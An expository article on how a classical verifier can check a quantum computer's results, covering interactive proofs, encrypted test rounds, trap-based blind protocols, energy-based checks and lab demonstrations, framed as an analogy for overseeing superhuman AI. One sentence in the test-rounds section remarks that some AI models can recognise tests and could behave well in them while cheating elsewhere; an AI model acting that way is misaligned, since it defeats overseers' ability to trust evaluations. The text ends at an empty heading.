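# How a classical computer can check a quantum computer, and what this suggests for overseeing superhuman AI

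## The problem of checking a more powerful computer

Verification of quantum computation is the area of theoretical computer science that studies how someone with an ordinary, or classical, computer can check a quantum computer's answers. A quantum computer stores information in quantum systems such as trapped ions or photons, and it can solve some problems in far fewer steps than any known classical method. This advantage is the reason to build one, but it also makes the results hard to check, because when a classical computer cannot redo the calculation, there is nothing to compare the answer with. People who oversee AI systems more capable than themselves face a similar problem.

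Researchers describe the problem as an exchange between two machines, a verifier and a prover. The verifier is weaker but trusted, and it decides whether a claimed result is right. The prover, which is more powerful and untrusted, claims the result and answers the verifier's questions. A prover "cheats" if it departs from the agreed procedure in any way, whether because of fraud or a hardware fault such as a drifting laser.

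### Answers that check themselves, and answers that do not

Some results can be checked without trusting whoever or whatever produced them. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges. The search took ten days and used about 30 years of graphics-processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking the factors takes one multiplication, and a reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and multiplying those endings gives 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as the 270-digit number does. The check doesn't depend on how the factors were found. The same month, the engineer Eric Lu posted a factor of a slightly smaller challenge number and credited only paper and pencil. A single division was enough to confirm it, as Scientific American's *Was this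 record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out.

Factors from a quantum computer would be just as easy to check by multiplication, whether or not a classical computer could have found them quickly. Shor's algorithm, a quantum procedure, factors numbers in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. No one has proved that classical computers cannot do the same. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, has just reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet, without naming the algorithms.

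In knot theory, a link is one or more closed loops of string, possibly tangled. The Jones polynomial, which dates from 1984, assigns each link an algebraic expression that stays the same however one deforms the link without cutting it, so links with different Jones polynomials cannot be deformed into each other. Calculating the polynomial exactly is probably too hard even for quantum computers. *A Polynomial Quantum Algorithm for Approximating the Jones Polynomial* (Aharonov, Jones and Landau, 2008) gives an explicit quantum algorithm that approximates its value at certain points in polynomial time. The output is a complex number with a margin of error, and nobody knows how to confirm such a number quickly with a classical computer for an arbitrary link.

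An experiment shows how awkward this is in practice. In *End-to-End Quantum Algorithms for the Jones Polynomial* (2025), Laakkonen, Rinaldi and colleagues ran the approximation on Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine H2-2. They wanted a benchmark that a classical computer could check at any size, so they started with links whose polynomial is quick to calculate classically and tangled them at random into equivalent links, which have the same polynomial. The benchmark measures the machine's noise well, but it works because the experimenters knew every answer beforehand.

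The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a classical computer can check quickly. *Verifying Quantum Computations at Scale* (Vidick, 2019) reports that complexity theorists strongly believe quantum computers can solve some problems outside NP. If every problem they can solve were in NP, there would be little left to study about how to check their answers.

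### Gottesman's question

Physicists usually test a theory by predicting the result of an experiment and then checking whether the prediction holds. In *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2013), Dorit Aharonov and Umesh Vazirani argued that this "predict and verify" method breaks down for complex quantum systems. Quantum mechanics has passed extremely precise tests, but only on systems simple enough for someone to work out the prediction. The known general methods for making these predictions take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Vidick puts the practical limit at around 80 photons, past which no supercomputer can predict the outcome of a nontrivial experiment. The theory might therefore fail for the very systems that are supposed to make quantum computers useful, and "predict and verify" would never reveal it.

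Other obvious ways to check a quantum computer are weak. Testing its parts, or a small version of it, means extrapolating to large scale, where its behaviour is in doubt. One could build several quantum computers on different technologies and compare their answers, but Broadbent (2015) objects in *How to Verify a Quantum Computation* that agreement confirms only that the devices behave alike on the given problem. The experimenter also cannot watch the calculation as it runs, because observing a quantum system partway through generally changes what it does next.

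Aharonov and Vazirani proposed replacing prediction with interaction. The experimenter asks the device a series of questions, chosen partly at random, and checks whether the answers are consistent, despite being unable to calculate the device's whole behaviour. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Daniel Gottesman had asked at a conference in February 2004 whether, in general, a quantum computer that solves a problem efficiently can also convince a classical verifier that its answer is right. In 2007, in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, Aaronson offered $25 of his own money for a proof that quantum computers can always "show their work", and another $25 for a certain formal kind of counterexample.

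### Qubits, measurement and entanglement

Stating the question precisely requires a little quantum mechanics. A bit is 0 or 1, while a qubit, its quantum counterpart, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring a qubit in the standard basis, also called the Z basis, gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². For example, a qubit in the state 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64.

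One can also measure the same qubit in the Hadamard basis, or X basis. The two outcomes correspond to the states |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The amplitude of |+⟩ is (α + β)/√2, and the amplitude of |−⟩ is (α − β)/√2. The example qubit, 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, has amplitude 1.4/√2 for |+⟩, so it gives "+" in 98 percent of cases. If the sign of the second amplitude changes, the state becomes 0.6|0⟩ − 0.8|1⟩, which gives "+" in only 2 percent of cases. A Z measurement cannot distinguish these two states, because its outcomes have the same probabilities for both.

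No one can collect both kinds of information from a single qubit, because measuring it leaves it in the state that matches the outcome. If someone measures the first example qubit in the Z basis and gets 0, the qubit is now in state |0⟩, which equals (|+⟩ + |−⟩)/√2. An X measurement will then give "+" half the time, and the earlier 98 percent can't be recovered from this qubit. Measuring X first would spoil the Z statistics in the same way.

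The state of n qubits has one amplitude for every string of n bits, or 2ⁿ in all. For 80 qubits that is about 10²⁴ amplitudes, too many for a classical computer to write out. Most of these states are entangled, meaning they cannot be split into a separate state for each qubit. The standard example is the EPR pair, named after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, in which two parties each hold one qubit of the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. If this state were a product of (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) and (c|0⟩ + d|1⟩), then ad would have to be zero, since |01⟩ does not occur, while ac and bd would both have to be nonzero. This is impossible, because if ad is zero then a or d is zero, which makes ac or bd zero too.

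When both parties measure their halves of an EPR pair in the Z basis, each gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and their results always agree. Their results also always agree when both measure in the X basis, because the EPR pair can be written as (|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2. Two qubits that are only classically correlated, prepared at random as |00⟩ or |11⟩, would also always agree in the Z basis, but they would agree in the X basis only half the time. If one party measures an EPR pair in Z and the other in X, the results are unrelated.

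### The class BQP

A quantum computer applies a sequence of gates, each acting on one or two qubits, and measures at the end. BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that it solves in polynomial time with small error. In the formal definition, a classical computer reads the input and writes out a quantum circuit in polynomial time. The circuit's output qubit gives 1 with probability at least 2/3 if the right answer is yes, and at most 1/3 if it is no. Considering only yes-or-no problems loses little generality. For example, "Does this number have a prime factor between k₁ and k₂?" is in BQP, and about 450 questions of that form, each halving the range, are enough to find a 135-digit factor.

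A problem is BQP-complete if it lies in BQP and every other problem in BQP translates into it in polynomial time. Approximating the Jones polynomial of a link is one such problem, and *The BQP-hardness of approximating the Jones Polynomial* calls it perhaps the most natural one known. In the version that Laakkonen and colleagues describe, the link is made from a braid, a set of strands that cross over and under each other, by joining neighbouring ends in pairs. Each crossing becomes a small quantum operation. The value of the polynomial at the fifth root of unity is then a known factor times a single amplitude of the resulting circuit. The permitted error grows exponentially with the number of strands, yet the problem is still as hard as anything in BQP. A general way to check this quantity could therefore be used to check every computation in BQP.

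### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists had a theory of how a prover can convince a verifier through conversation before anyone applied it to quantum computers, and Aaronson explained it with an example that needs no quantum mechanics. The example uses two graphs, which are networks of dots joined by lines. G is a triangle plus a separate fourth dot, and H is four dots joined in a row, so each has four dots and three lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the dots turns one graph into the other. To test this, the verifier secretly picks G or H by a coin flip, shuffles the labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from.

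If the claim is true, a prover that can compare graphs always answers correctly. If it is false, the shuffled graph gives no information about the coin flip, so any prover, however powerful, is right half the time. The verifier could easily check graphs of four dots without this procedure, but the same argument applies to graphs with thousands. The verifier ends up convinced but has no certificate that would convince a third person.

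A protocol's completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, meaning one that follows the protocol. Its soundness error is the highest probability with which a cheating prover can get a false claim accepted. Here, completeness is 1 and soundness error is 1/2. Without the verifier's randomness, the prover could foresee every question and send the whole conversation at once as a written certificate, so interaction would not let the verifier check any problems outside NP.

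Repetition quickly shrinks a soundness error of 1/2. Suppose the verifier plays 20 rounds in a row with fresh coin flips and accepts only if every answer is right. A false claim then passes with probability (1/2)²⁰, less than one in a million. Many protocols have completeness below 1 and need a more lenient rule. The usual textbook definition requires completeness of at least 2/3 and soundness error of at most 1/3. Under that definition, requiring 20 successes out of 20 could reject an honest prover more than 99.9 percent of the time. The verifier can instead take a majority vote over k rounds, which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict in either direction to at most (8/9) raised to the power k/2. For three rounds this bound is weak, and the actual error can still be 26 percent. At 301 rounds the error is below one in ten million. This takes 301 times the work, so later comparisons between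 protocols have to count repetitions as well as the work in a single run.

So far we have assumed that a cheating prover may have unlimited computing power. A protocol that is sound even against such a prover is called a proof system. An argument system is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, and only if some particular problem is too hard for them. A way to fool the verifier may exist, but finding it would require solving that problem. Before anyone had such a protocol for quantum computations, Broadbent wrote that if the verifier accepts, either the computation was right or the prover has broken the hardness assumption. Since the prover here is a quantum computer, the problem has to be hard for quantum computers too, which rules out factoring.

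### How strong the honest prover may be

The definition of completeness does not limit the power of the honest prover, which matters a great deal for Gottesman's question. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that a classical verifier can in principle check any problem in BQP with a known interactive proof. But the prover has to calculate exponentially large sums that seem out of reach for quantum computers, so the protocol is little help to someone who wants to check a quantum computer's output. IQOQI, a research institute in Vienna, includes Gottesman's question in its list of open quantum problems, and its *Single-prover interactive proofs for quantum computations* concludes that the theorem gives no feasible way to certify real machines.

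The honest prover must therefore be an ordinary quantum computer that can do the original calculation, plus any extra work the verifier's questions require, in polynomial time. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls a protocol "doubly efficient" when its classical verifier and its quantum prover both run in polynomial time. This limit on the prover applies only to the honest one, and in a proof system a cheating prover may still have unlimited computing power.

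Researchers have met the demand by changing the setting in one of three ways, which *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Mantri, 2026) compares. In the first, the verifier has a small quantum device that can prepare or measure a few qubits at a time, and soundness holds against provers of any power. In the second, a fully classical verifier questions two provers that share entangled qubits but cannot communicate, and checks their answers against each other. In the third, a fully classical verifier questions a single prover, and soundness depends on the assumption that a certain problem is hard for quantum computers. Urmila Mahadev used this approach in 2018 with learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random mistakes. Researchers are still testing that assumption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s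 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on some structured variants of the problem, while Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured kind.

Gottesman's question is still open for a classical verifier with a single prover and no assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. No one has found a doubly efficient protocol that covers all of BQP under these conditions, or proved that none exists.

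## Verifiers that send secret qubits

If an otherwise classical verifier can prepare single qubits and send them to the prover, there is a proof system for every problem in BQP. Broadbent gave an especially simple one. The verifier encrypts every qubit it sends and mixes the real computation with tests whose outcomes it knows in advance. The encryption prevents the prover from distinguishing the tests from the computation.

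### The quantum one-time pad

The encryption uses two operations. X exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩, and Z flips the sign of the amplitude of |1⟩. For each qubit, the verifier draws two secret random bits, a and b, then applies Z if b is 1 and then X if a is 1, which is written XᵃZᵇ. Anyone who knows a and b can undo the operations, but the qubit looks completely random to anyone else.

The earlier example qubit, 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, shows the effect. After encryption, a Z measurement gives 0 with probability 0.36 if a is 0 and 0.64 if a is 1, which averages to one half. An X measurement gives "+" with probability 0.98 if b is 0 and 0.02 if b is 1, which also averages to one half.

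To cover every possible measurement at once, physicists use the density matrix, a two-by-two table that fixes the probabilities of all outcomes. For α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ the diagonal entries are |α|² and |β|², and the other two are αβ* and α*β, where the star marks the complex conjugate. If someone picks the state at random, its table is the average of the tables for the possible states. Averaging over b cancels the off-diagonal entries, because Z flips their signs. Averaging over a turns both diagonal entries into (|α|² + |β|²)/2, which is 1/2, because X swaps them. With ρ for the table of the original qubit, I for the identity matrix and a sum over the four keys,

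¼ Σ XᵃZᵇ ρ ZᵇXᵃ = I/2.

Neither α nor β appears on the right, so the prover learns nothing about the state, however much computing power it has.

### Computing on encrypted qubits

The prover must now compute on these qubits without the key. For some gates this is easy, because the verifier can adjust its record of the key. If the circuit calls for an X or a Z, the prover does nothing and the verifier flips a or b. If the prover applies the Hadamard gate H, which turns |0⟩ into |+⟩ and |1⟩ into |−⟩, the verifier swaps a and b. The CNOT gate flips a target qubit whenever a control qubit is 1. After a CNOT, the verifier adds the control's a to the target's a, and the target's b to the control's b, counting 1 + 1 as 0. For example, keys of (1, 0) on the control and (0, 1) on the target both become (1, 1).

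A classical computer can efficiently simulate circuits built only from such gates, called Clifford gates, so they are no use here. Adding one more gate, usually T, makes every quantum computation possible. T multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn. If a is 1, the encryption has swapped the two amplitudes, so T turns the wrong one. The result is then off by a quarter turn, a gate called P, which no change of key can correct. The verifier could tell the prover to undo the P, but that would reveal a.

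Broadbent's solution uses an extra qubit for each T gate. The verifier prepares T|+⟩ and disguises it by applying P if a secret random bit y is 1, then applying Z at random, and sends it to the prover. The prover applies a CNOT from the new qubit to the data qubit, measures the data qubit and reports the result c. The data are now on the new qubit with the T applied, but perhaps with an unwanted P as well. The verifier replies with the sum of a, c and y, again counting 1 + 1 as 0, and the prover applies P if the reply is 1. Since y is random and secret, the reply looks random to the prover and reveals nothing about a.

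The verifier has to prepare qubits in ten different states, including those used for the tests: |0⟩, |1⟩, and eight of the form (|0⟩ + e^(iθ)|1⟩)/√2, where θ is a multiple of π/4. It can send all the qubits at the start and needs no quantum memory. After that, it exchanges only classical messages with the quantum computer. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) replaces these qubits with classical messages too, but requires a cryptographic assumption.

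### Hidden test rounds

The verifier secretly makes each round a computation round, an X-test or a Z-test, each with probability 1/3. In a computation round it sends encrypted zeros, the prover runs the circuit, and the verifier accepts if the decrypted output bit supports the claim. In an X-test it also sends encrypted zeros, but it prepares the additional qubits so that the circuit does nothing, and the output must decrypt to 0. In a Z-test it sends encrypted |+⟩ states, and again the circuit does nothing. CNOT gates don't interfere with either test, because they leave both |00⟩ and |++⟩ unchanged.

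Hadamard gates would disrupt an X-test by turning its zeros into |+⟩ states. Broadbent therefore has the prover replace each H with the sequence HPHPHPH, which has the same effect. In the tests, the verifier neutralises the three P gates, and the four remaining H gates cancel out. Each P consists of two T gates, so every Hadamard in the original circuit requires six additional qubits.

The verifier also checks the bits that the prover reports during the computation. It can predict a bit only if the additional qubit was an encrypted |0⟩ or |1⟩. Each T gate gets such a qubit in exactly one of the two tests, so together the tests cover every T gate.

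The argument fails if the prover can recognise a test, as some AI models can, because it could then behave well in tests and cheat elsewhere. To rule this out, Broadbent considers a variant in which the verifier keeps one half of each EPR pair and sends the prover the other half, along with random bits. Measuring a kept half in the Z basis leaves the prover's half in |0⟩ or |1⟩ at random, and measuring it in the X basis leaves |+⟩ or |−⟩. The verifier can therefore wait until the prover has finished before choosing between test and computation, so the prover's behaviour cannot depend on that choice. Every prover passes with the same probability in this variant as in the real protocol.

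### The chance of catching a cheat

The soundness proof first shows that any cheating is equivalent to following the protocol and then applying another operation just before the measurements. Averaging over the secret keys reduces this operation to a random choice among simple errors, namely X, Z, both or neither on each qubit. The prover reports only results in the Z basis, so a Z error changes nothing, while an X error flips a reported bit.

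Let q be the probability that the cheating flips at least one reported bit, and suppose the claim is false. Any flip shows up in at least one of the two tests, so a test round exposes it with probability at least q/2. If nothing flips, a computation round gives the honest result, which goes against the false claim with probability at least 2/3. To be safe, assume that every flip in a computation round fools the verifier. Two thirds of the rounds are tests, so the probability of rejection is at least

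(2/3)(q/2) + (1/3)(2/3)(1 − q) = 2/9 + q/9.

This is smallest at q = 0, so flipping bits cannot reduce the risk of rejection below the 2/9 that the bound gives for honest behaviour. A false claim therefore passes a round with probability at most 7/9, while a true claim from an honest prover passes with probability at least 2/3 + (1/3)(2/3) = 8/9. If the verifier repeats the round about 2,240 times and accepts when more than 5/6 of the repetitions pass, both kinds of error fall below one in a million. The work in each round grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit.

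Suppose a prover always flips the final output bit. It fails every X-test but passes every Z-test, where the output doesn't count, so each round has a one-in-three chance of exposing it. Its chance of failing no test in 20 rounds is (2/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. A prover that flipped the bit in only one round in a hundred would probably go undetected for 20 rounds, but it would corrupt only about one percent of the computation rounds, too few to change the verdict.

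### Blindness, traps and authentication codes

Broadbent's prover knows the circuit but not which kind of round it is in. Other protocols hide the circuit too. A protocol is blind if the prover learns nothing about the input, the computation or the output except an upper limit on the computation's size (van Dam, Grimbergen and Wehner, *Verifiable blind quantum computing*, 2026). These protocols usually rely on measurement-based computation, in which the prover entangles many qubits into a network and then measures them one by one. The measurement angles make up the program. The verifier prepares each qubit with a secret angle θ, chosen uniformly at random from the eight multiples of π/4, and sends it to the prover. When the program calls for the angle φ, the verifier asks for a measurement at φ + θ + πr, where r is a random bit that disguises the result. Because θ is random, the requested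 angle is random whatever φ is.

*Unconditionally verifiable blind computation* (Fitzsimons and Kashefi, 2012) added traps to blind computation. The verifier surrounds a qubit with "dummies" in the state |0⟩ or |1⟩, which the entangling gates cannot entangle with it. This isolated qubit is a trap. The verifier asks the prover to measure it at its secret angle and knows what the result should be. As *Optimizing Resource Costs* (2026) stresses, the prover cannot distinguish the instructions for a trap from those for a computation qubit. A single trap is weak protection, because a prover that tampers with one qubit out of N hits the trap with probability 1/N. Fitzsimons and Kashefi therefore combined the traps with an error-correcting code that repairs small amounts of damage. The prover then has to tamper with many qubits to do harm, and its chance of missing the traps becomes exponentially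 small. Many later protocols put the traps in separate test rounds, and *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) studies how the verifier should choose their positions.

*Interactive Proofs For Quantum Computations* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and Eban, 2008) starts from authentication codes, which let the holder of a secret key detect tampering with a quantum message. One of its codes spreads a message over 2d + 1 quantum systems using the values of a polynomial of degree at most d. The verifier multiplies each value by a secret plus or minus sign and adds a one-time pad. The prover can apply Clifford gates to the encoded data without knowing the signs. A 2017 version with the same title, and with Urmila Mahadev as a fourth author, supplied a missing security proof and showed that tampering goes unnoticed with probability at most 2⁻ᵈ. With d = 20, that probability is less than one in a million, and each system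 is encoded in 41. The verifier has to do the encoding itself, which requires a small quantum computer of fixed size, considerably more than Broadbent's protocol requires.

### Laboratory demonstrations

Barz, Fitzsimons and colleagues ran the first demonstration, using four photonic qubits (*Experimental verification of quantum computations*, 2013). They set traps on each qubit, and the results were correct well over 90 percent of the time. They also ran a hidden entanglement test and measured a score of 2.498 ± 0.158, above the maximum of 2 possible without entanglement. Only two of the four qubits had fully hidden states, so the blindness depended partly on assuming that the prover did not know the experimenters' choices.

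Photons also get lost, and purely photonic experiments must discard the runs where this happens. Drmota, Nadlinger and colleagues at Oxford avoided this by keeping the data in ions (*Verifiable blind quantum computing with trapped ions and single photons*, 2023). Their prover had one calcium ion as memory and one strontium ion that emitted photons into an optical fibre. The verifier measured each photon's polarisation, which put the strontium ion into a state known only to the verifier, much as in Broadbent's variant with EPR pairs. The setup leaked about 0.03 bits of information per step, mostly through mismatched delays in the electronics.

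Real machines make errors even when nobody cheats, so the verifier has to tolerate some failed tests. If noise spoils half of the computation rounds, a majority vote over them becomes unreliable. The same noise would also spoil half of the test rounds. There are two kinds of test, and each fault shows up in at least one of them, so at least a quarter of the tests would fail. The failure rate therefore has to stay below 25 percent. Drmota and colleagues expected a rate of about 18 percent for a computation on two qubits. At that rate, they predicted that 24,000 rounds, 14,400 of them tests, would reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to one in 100,000. With three qubits, the failure rate was too high. The distance between the parties also matters, and simulations in *Hardware requirements for trapped-ion based verifiable blind quantum computing* (2024) showed that the combined flaws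 of existing ion traps ruled out a secure five-qubit version over 50 kilometres.

*On-Chip Verified Quantum Computation with an Ion-Trap Quantum Processing Unit* (Gustiani, Leichtle and colleagues, 2024) reached much larger sizes by doing without a separate verifier. Quantinuum's 20-qubit H1-1 prepared the "secret" qubits itself and reused its ions to run computations on networks of up to 52 qubits, with average test failure rates below 25 percent. This procedure can detect noise but not a dishonest prover. It also assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the secret states. The measured dependence weakens the guarantee by at most 0.011 per prepared qubit. That bound may be much too pessimistic, but it adds up to 0.57 for a single round on 52 qubits, and over many rounds it leaves no guarantee.

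### Simpler devices and average values

Researchers have recently tried to make the verifier's equipment cheaper. *Towards practical secure delegated quantum computing with semi-classical light* (Bourdoncle, Emeriau and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the verifier only adjusts weak laser pulses, and the prover's hardware converts them into qubits. van Dam and colleagues compared devices that emit, measure or rotate single photons. They favour both the Oxford method of measuring a photon entangled with the prover's qubit and a source whose photons bounce off an optical cavity at the prover's end.

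Majority voting also limits these protocols to yes-or-no questions. Many planned uses of quantum computers instead require the average value of some quantity, such as the energy of a molecule. Every bad round shifts an average, even when there are too few bad rounds to change a majority vote. Yang, Kashefi and Ollivier (2025), in *Verifiable blind observable estimation*, proved that the verifier can still average the computation rounds directly, with no additional qubits, if it sets a stricter limit on failed tests. The permitted failure rate must be less than the permitted error in the average divided by the number of kinds of test. With two kinds of test and a permitted error of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, fewer than 2.5 percent of the tests may fail, a limit the Oxford machine would far exceed. *Verifiable blind probabilistic error cancellation* (2026) combines this kind of estimate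 with a technique for cancelling the effect of honest noise on the average.

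## Verifiers that only measure qubits

In Broadbent's protocol, the verifier prepares qubits and the prover computes on them. The prover can instead send qubits to the verifier, which only measures each one in the Z or the X basis. This works because one can translate the statement "this circuit outputs 1" into a statement about energy, and the verifier can estimate an energy by measuring a few qubits at a time.

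### From a circuit to an energy

A Hamiltonian is a matrix that determines the energy of every state of a physical system. A local Hamiltonian is a sum of terms that each act on only a few qubits. Its ground state is the state with the lowest energy.

Aharonov and Naveh's *Quantum NP* explains the link to computation with a classical puzzle. The puzzle is a list of conditions on bits, such as "bit 1 is 1, or bit 2 is 1, or bit 3 is 0", and each condition that the bits violate adds one unit of energy. The lowest energy is zero if some choice of bits satisfies the whole list, and at least 1 otherwise. Such a list can check an entire classical computation. The bits record the computer's memory at every step, and each condition compares a few of them with nearby bits from the previous step.

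A list of quantum states, one for each step, would not work in the same way. Two very different entangled states can be identical on every set of five qubits, so terms that act on five qubits cannot be used to check whether one state follows from another. Alexei Kitaev, using an idea of Richard Feynman's, solved this by putting the steps into a superposition and tagging each with a clock. Measuring one qubit can then compare two states of any size. For example, in the state (|0⟩|α⟩ + |1⟩|β⟩)/√2, the first qubit is the clock. If α and β are the same state, the clock qubit is in the state |+⟩ and an X measurement on it always gives "+", whereas if α and β are perfectly distinguishable, the measurement gives "+" only half the time.

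### The history state of a three-gate circuit

Suppose a circuit applies H, then Z, then H to a qubit that starts as |0⟩. The qubit passes through |+⟩ and |−⟩ and ends as |1⟩, so the circuit outputs 1 with certainty. Its history state is

½ ( |0⟩|t=0⟩ + |+⟩|t=1⟩ + |−⟩|t=2⟩ + |1⟩|t=3⟩ ).

A circuit with g gates has g + 1 such pieces, all with equal weight. To prepare the state, the prover puts the clock into an equal superposition of all times, then applies each gate only to the pieces whose clock time has reached that gate.

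A cheating prover can send anything. Let |ψₜ⟩ be the piece of its state that goes with time t, with the squared lengths of all the pieces adding up to 1. The input term adds the probability of finding the clock at 0 and the data qubit wrongly in |1⟩. The output term adds the probability of finding the clock at its final time and the output qubit in |0⟩. For the gate Uₜ, the term is

½ ( I⊗|t⟩⟨t| + I⊗|t−1⟩⟨t−1| − Uₜ⊗|t⟩⟨t−1| − Uₜ†⊗|t−1⟩⟨t| ),

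and its energy works out to ½‖ψₜ − Uₜψₜ₋₁‖², half the squared distance between the piece at time t and what the gate should have produced. In the history state above, all of these are zero.

If we replace the Z gate with one that does nothing, the circuit outputs 0, but the prover still claims that it outputs 1. If the prover sends the true history of the new circuit, the output term adds ¼. If it sends the old history state instead, the output term adds nothing, but the middle gate adds ½‖½|−⟩ − ½|+⟩‖², which is also ¼. The prover can get a lower total by sending the true history with less weight on the late times, for example 48, 35, 15 and 2 percent. The wrong output then adds about 0.02 and the uneven weights add about 0.06 through the gate terms, for a total of 0.076.

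No state does better than this. Watson (2019), in *Detailed Analysis of Circuit-to-Hamiltonian Mappings*, shows that if a circuit rejects almost with certainty, its lowest energy is extremely close to

1 − cos( π / (2(g + 1)) ),

which is 0.076 for three gates. If a circuit accepts with probability 1 − ε, on the other hand, its history state has energy at most ε, and repeating the computation inside the circuit makes ε tiny. A sufficiently low energy is therefore possible only if the circuit accepts.

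The clock must also be made of qubits. Kitaev's construction represents the four times as 000, 100, 110 and 111, so that each term involves at most three clock qubits and two data qubits. Another term penalises any clock reading in which a 1 follows a 0.

Deciding whether an arbitrary local Hamiltonian has a low-energy state is probably too hard even for a quantum computer. Kitaev proved that this problem is complete for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, in which the certificate is a quantum state. The honest prover avoids the difficulty because its Hamiltonian comes from a circuit it can run.

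### Hamiltonians made of X and Z

A verifier that measures single qubits cannot measure a five-qubit term directly, but it can split the term into products of simple measurements. The Hadamard gate, for example, equals (X + Z)/√2. For a circuit that consists of this gate alone, one clock qubit is enough, and the gate term is

½ ( 1 − (X⊗X + Z⊗X)/√2 ),

with the data qubit on the left of each product and the clock qubit on the right. To estimate the average of Z⊗X, the verifier measures the data qubit in the Z basis and the clock qubit in the X basis. It counts 0 and "+" as +1, counts 1 and "−" as −1, and multiplies the two results. In the same way, the whole Hamiltonian of the three-gate circuit becomes a constant plus 19 products of X and Z on at most four qubits.

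The review *Adiabatic Quantum Computing* (2016) describes how to do this for general circuits. Any quantum circuit has an equivalent built from gates with real matrices, which makes every energy term real. Extra qubits with strong couplings, called "gadgets", then imitate each five-qubit term using two-qubit terms. In *Realizable Hamiltonians for universal adiabatic quantum computers*, Biamonte and Love (2007) showed that even X, Z, X⊗X and Z⊗Z terms alone are enough. Researchers call a Hamiltonian made only of X and Z an XZ Hamiltonian.

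### The measure-only protocol

*Post hoc verification with a single prover* (Morimae and Fitzsimons, 2016) builds a proof system for BQP on this reduction. The verifier and prover both compute the XZ Hamiltonian from the circuit. Apart from a constant, it is a sum of products S, each multiplied by a coefficient d_S. The prover sends the ground state one qubit at a time. The verifier secretly picks one product, with probability proportional to the size of its coefficient, then measures the two qubits involved and discards the others, so it needs no quantum memory. The test passes if the product of the measurement results has the opposite sign to d_S, because such a result lowers the energy.

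The probability of passing follows directly. A product S with average value ⟨S⟩ has the required sign with probability ½(1 − sign(d_S)⟨S⟩). Let D be the sum of all |d_S|. Averaging over the verifier's choice gives

P(pass) = ½ − E/(2D),

where E is the energy of the state, leaving out the constant. A lower energy means a higher pass rate. To prove that a circuit outputs 0, the prover adds an X gate that flips the output, and proves that the new circuit outputs 1.

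If we apply the same rule to products on up to four qubits in the three-gate example, D is about 3.79. An honest prover passes 71.4 percent of the time, while no prover passes more than 70.4 percent for the circuit without the Z gate. The honest prover often fails because its state has a definite total energy but no definite value for most of the individual products.

The measurement method is a few years older. Norbert Schuch posted it on a question-and-answer site in 2012, and Morimae, Nagaj and Schuch worked it out for all of QMA in *Quantum proofs can be verified using only single qubit measurements* (2015). Hangleiter and colleagues wanted to certify that an experiment had prepared the ground state of a given Hamiltonian. According to the survey *Verification of quantum computation* (2017), they independently arrived at essentially the same protocol as Morimae and Fitzsimons.

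"Post hoc" means that the check comes after the computation. In *Post hoc verification of quantum computation*, Fitzsimons and Hajdušek (2015) had already described such checks, which can take place arbitrarily long afterwards if someone has prepared the right state. They also noted that these checks do not require blindness. The prover knows the circuit and the Hamiltonian, and the only secret is which product the verifier will measure. Broadbent's verifier has to encrypt its qubits to hide its choice of test, but this verifier sends the prover nothing. Holler and Natarajan point out that Mahadev's and Grilo's protocols, which have fully classical verifiers, also test for a low-energy history state.

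In *Verifiable measurement-only blind quantum computing with stabilizer testing* (Hayashi and Morimae, 2015), the prover sends a graph state, the entangled network of qubits used in measurement-based computation, and the verifier carries out the computation by measuring the qubits one by one. The prover receives no messages, so it cannot learn what the computation is. To catch a bad network, the verifier sometimes runs a test instead. For two connected qubits, the correct state is (|0⟩|+⟩ + |1⟩|−⟩)/√2, so a Z measurement on one and an X measurement on the other always give matching results. Larger networks have similar rules, one for each qubit, and a correct network never breaks them. Morimae and colleagues proved that a state that passes random combinations of these rules with probability at least 1 − ε differs from a correct one by at most √(2ε), which also limits how far the probability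 of any later result can shift. The drawback is that the computation rounds need measurements at angles other than X and Z.

### Dishonest states and entangled copies

In the energy test, a cheating prover can lower its state's energy by departing from the true history, as with the uneven weights above, but only down to a fixed minimum that applies to all states, including entangled and random ones. The pass rate depends only on the state's energy. If the circuit rejects, even the minimum is higher than the energy an honest prover reaches when the circuit accepts.

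A single test gives little evidence, so the verifier asks for many copies and counts how many pass. In the three-gate example, it could accept if more than 70.9 percent do. A cheating prover might entangle the copies so that their results depend on one another, but Aharonov and Naveh explain why this doesn't help. The verifier measures separate qubits in each copy, so one can analyse the tests as if they happened one after another. Earlier results may change the state of the next copy, but the same limit on energy applies to any state, so the next test still passes with probability at most 70.4 percent. The prover is therefore no more likely to exceed the threshold than if each copy passed independently with that probability.

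### Why the energy gap shrinks

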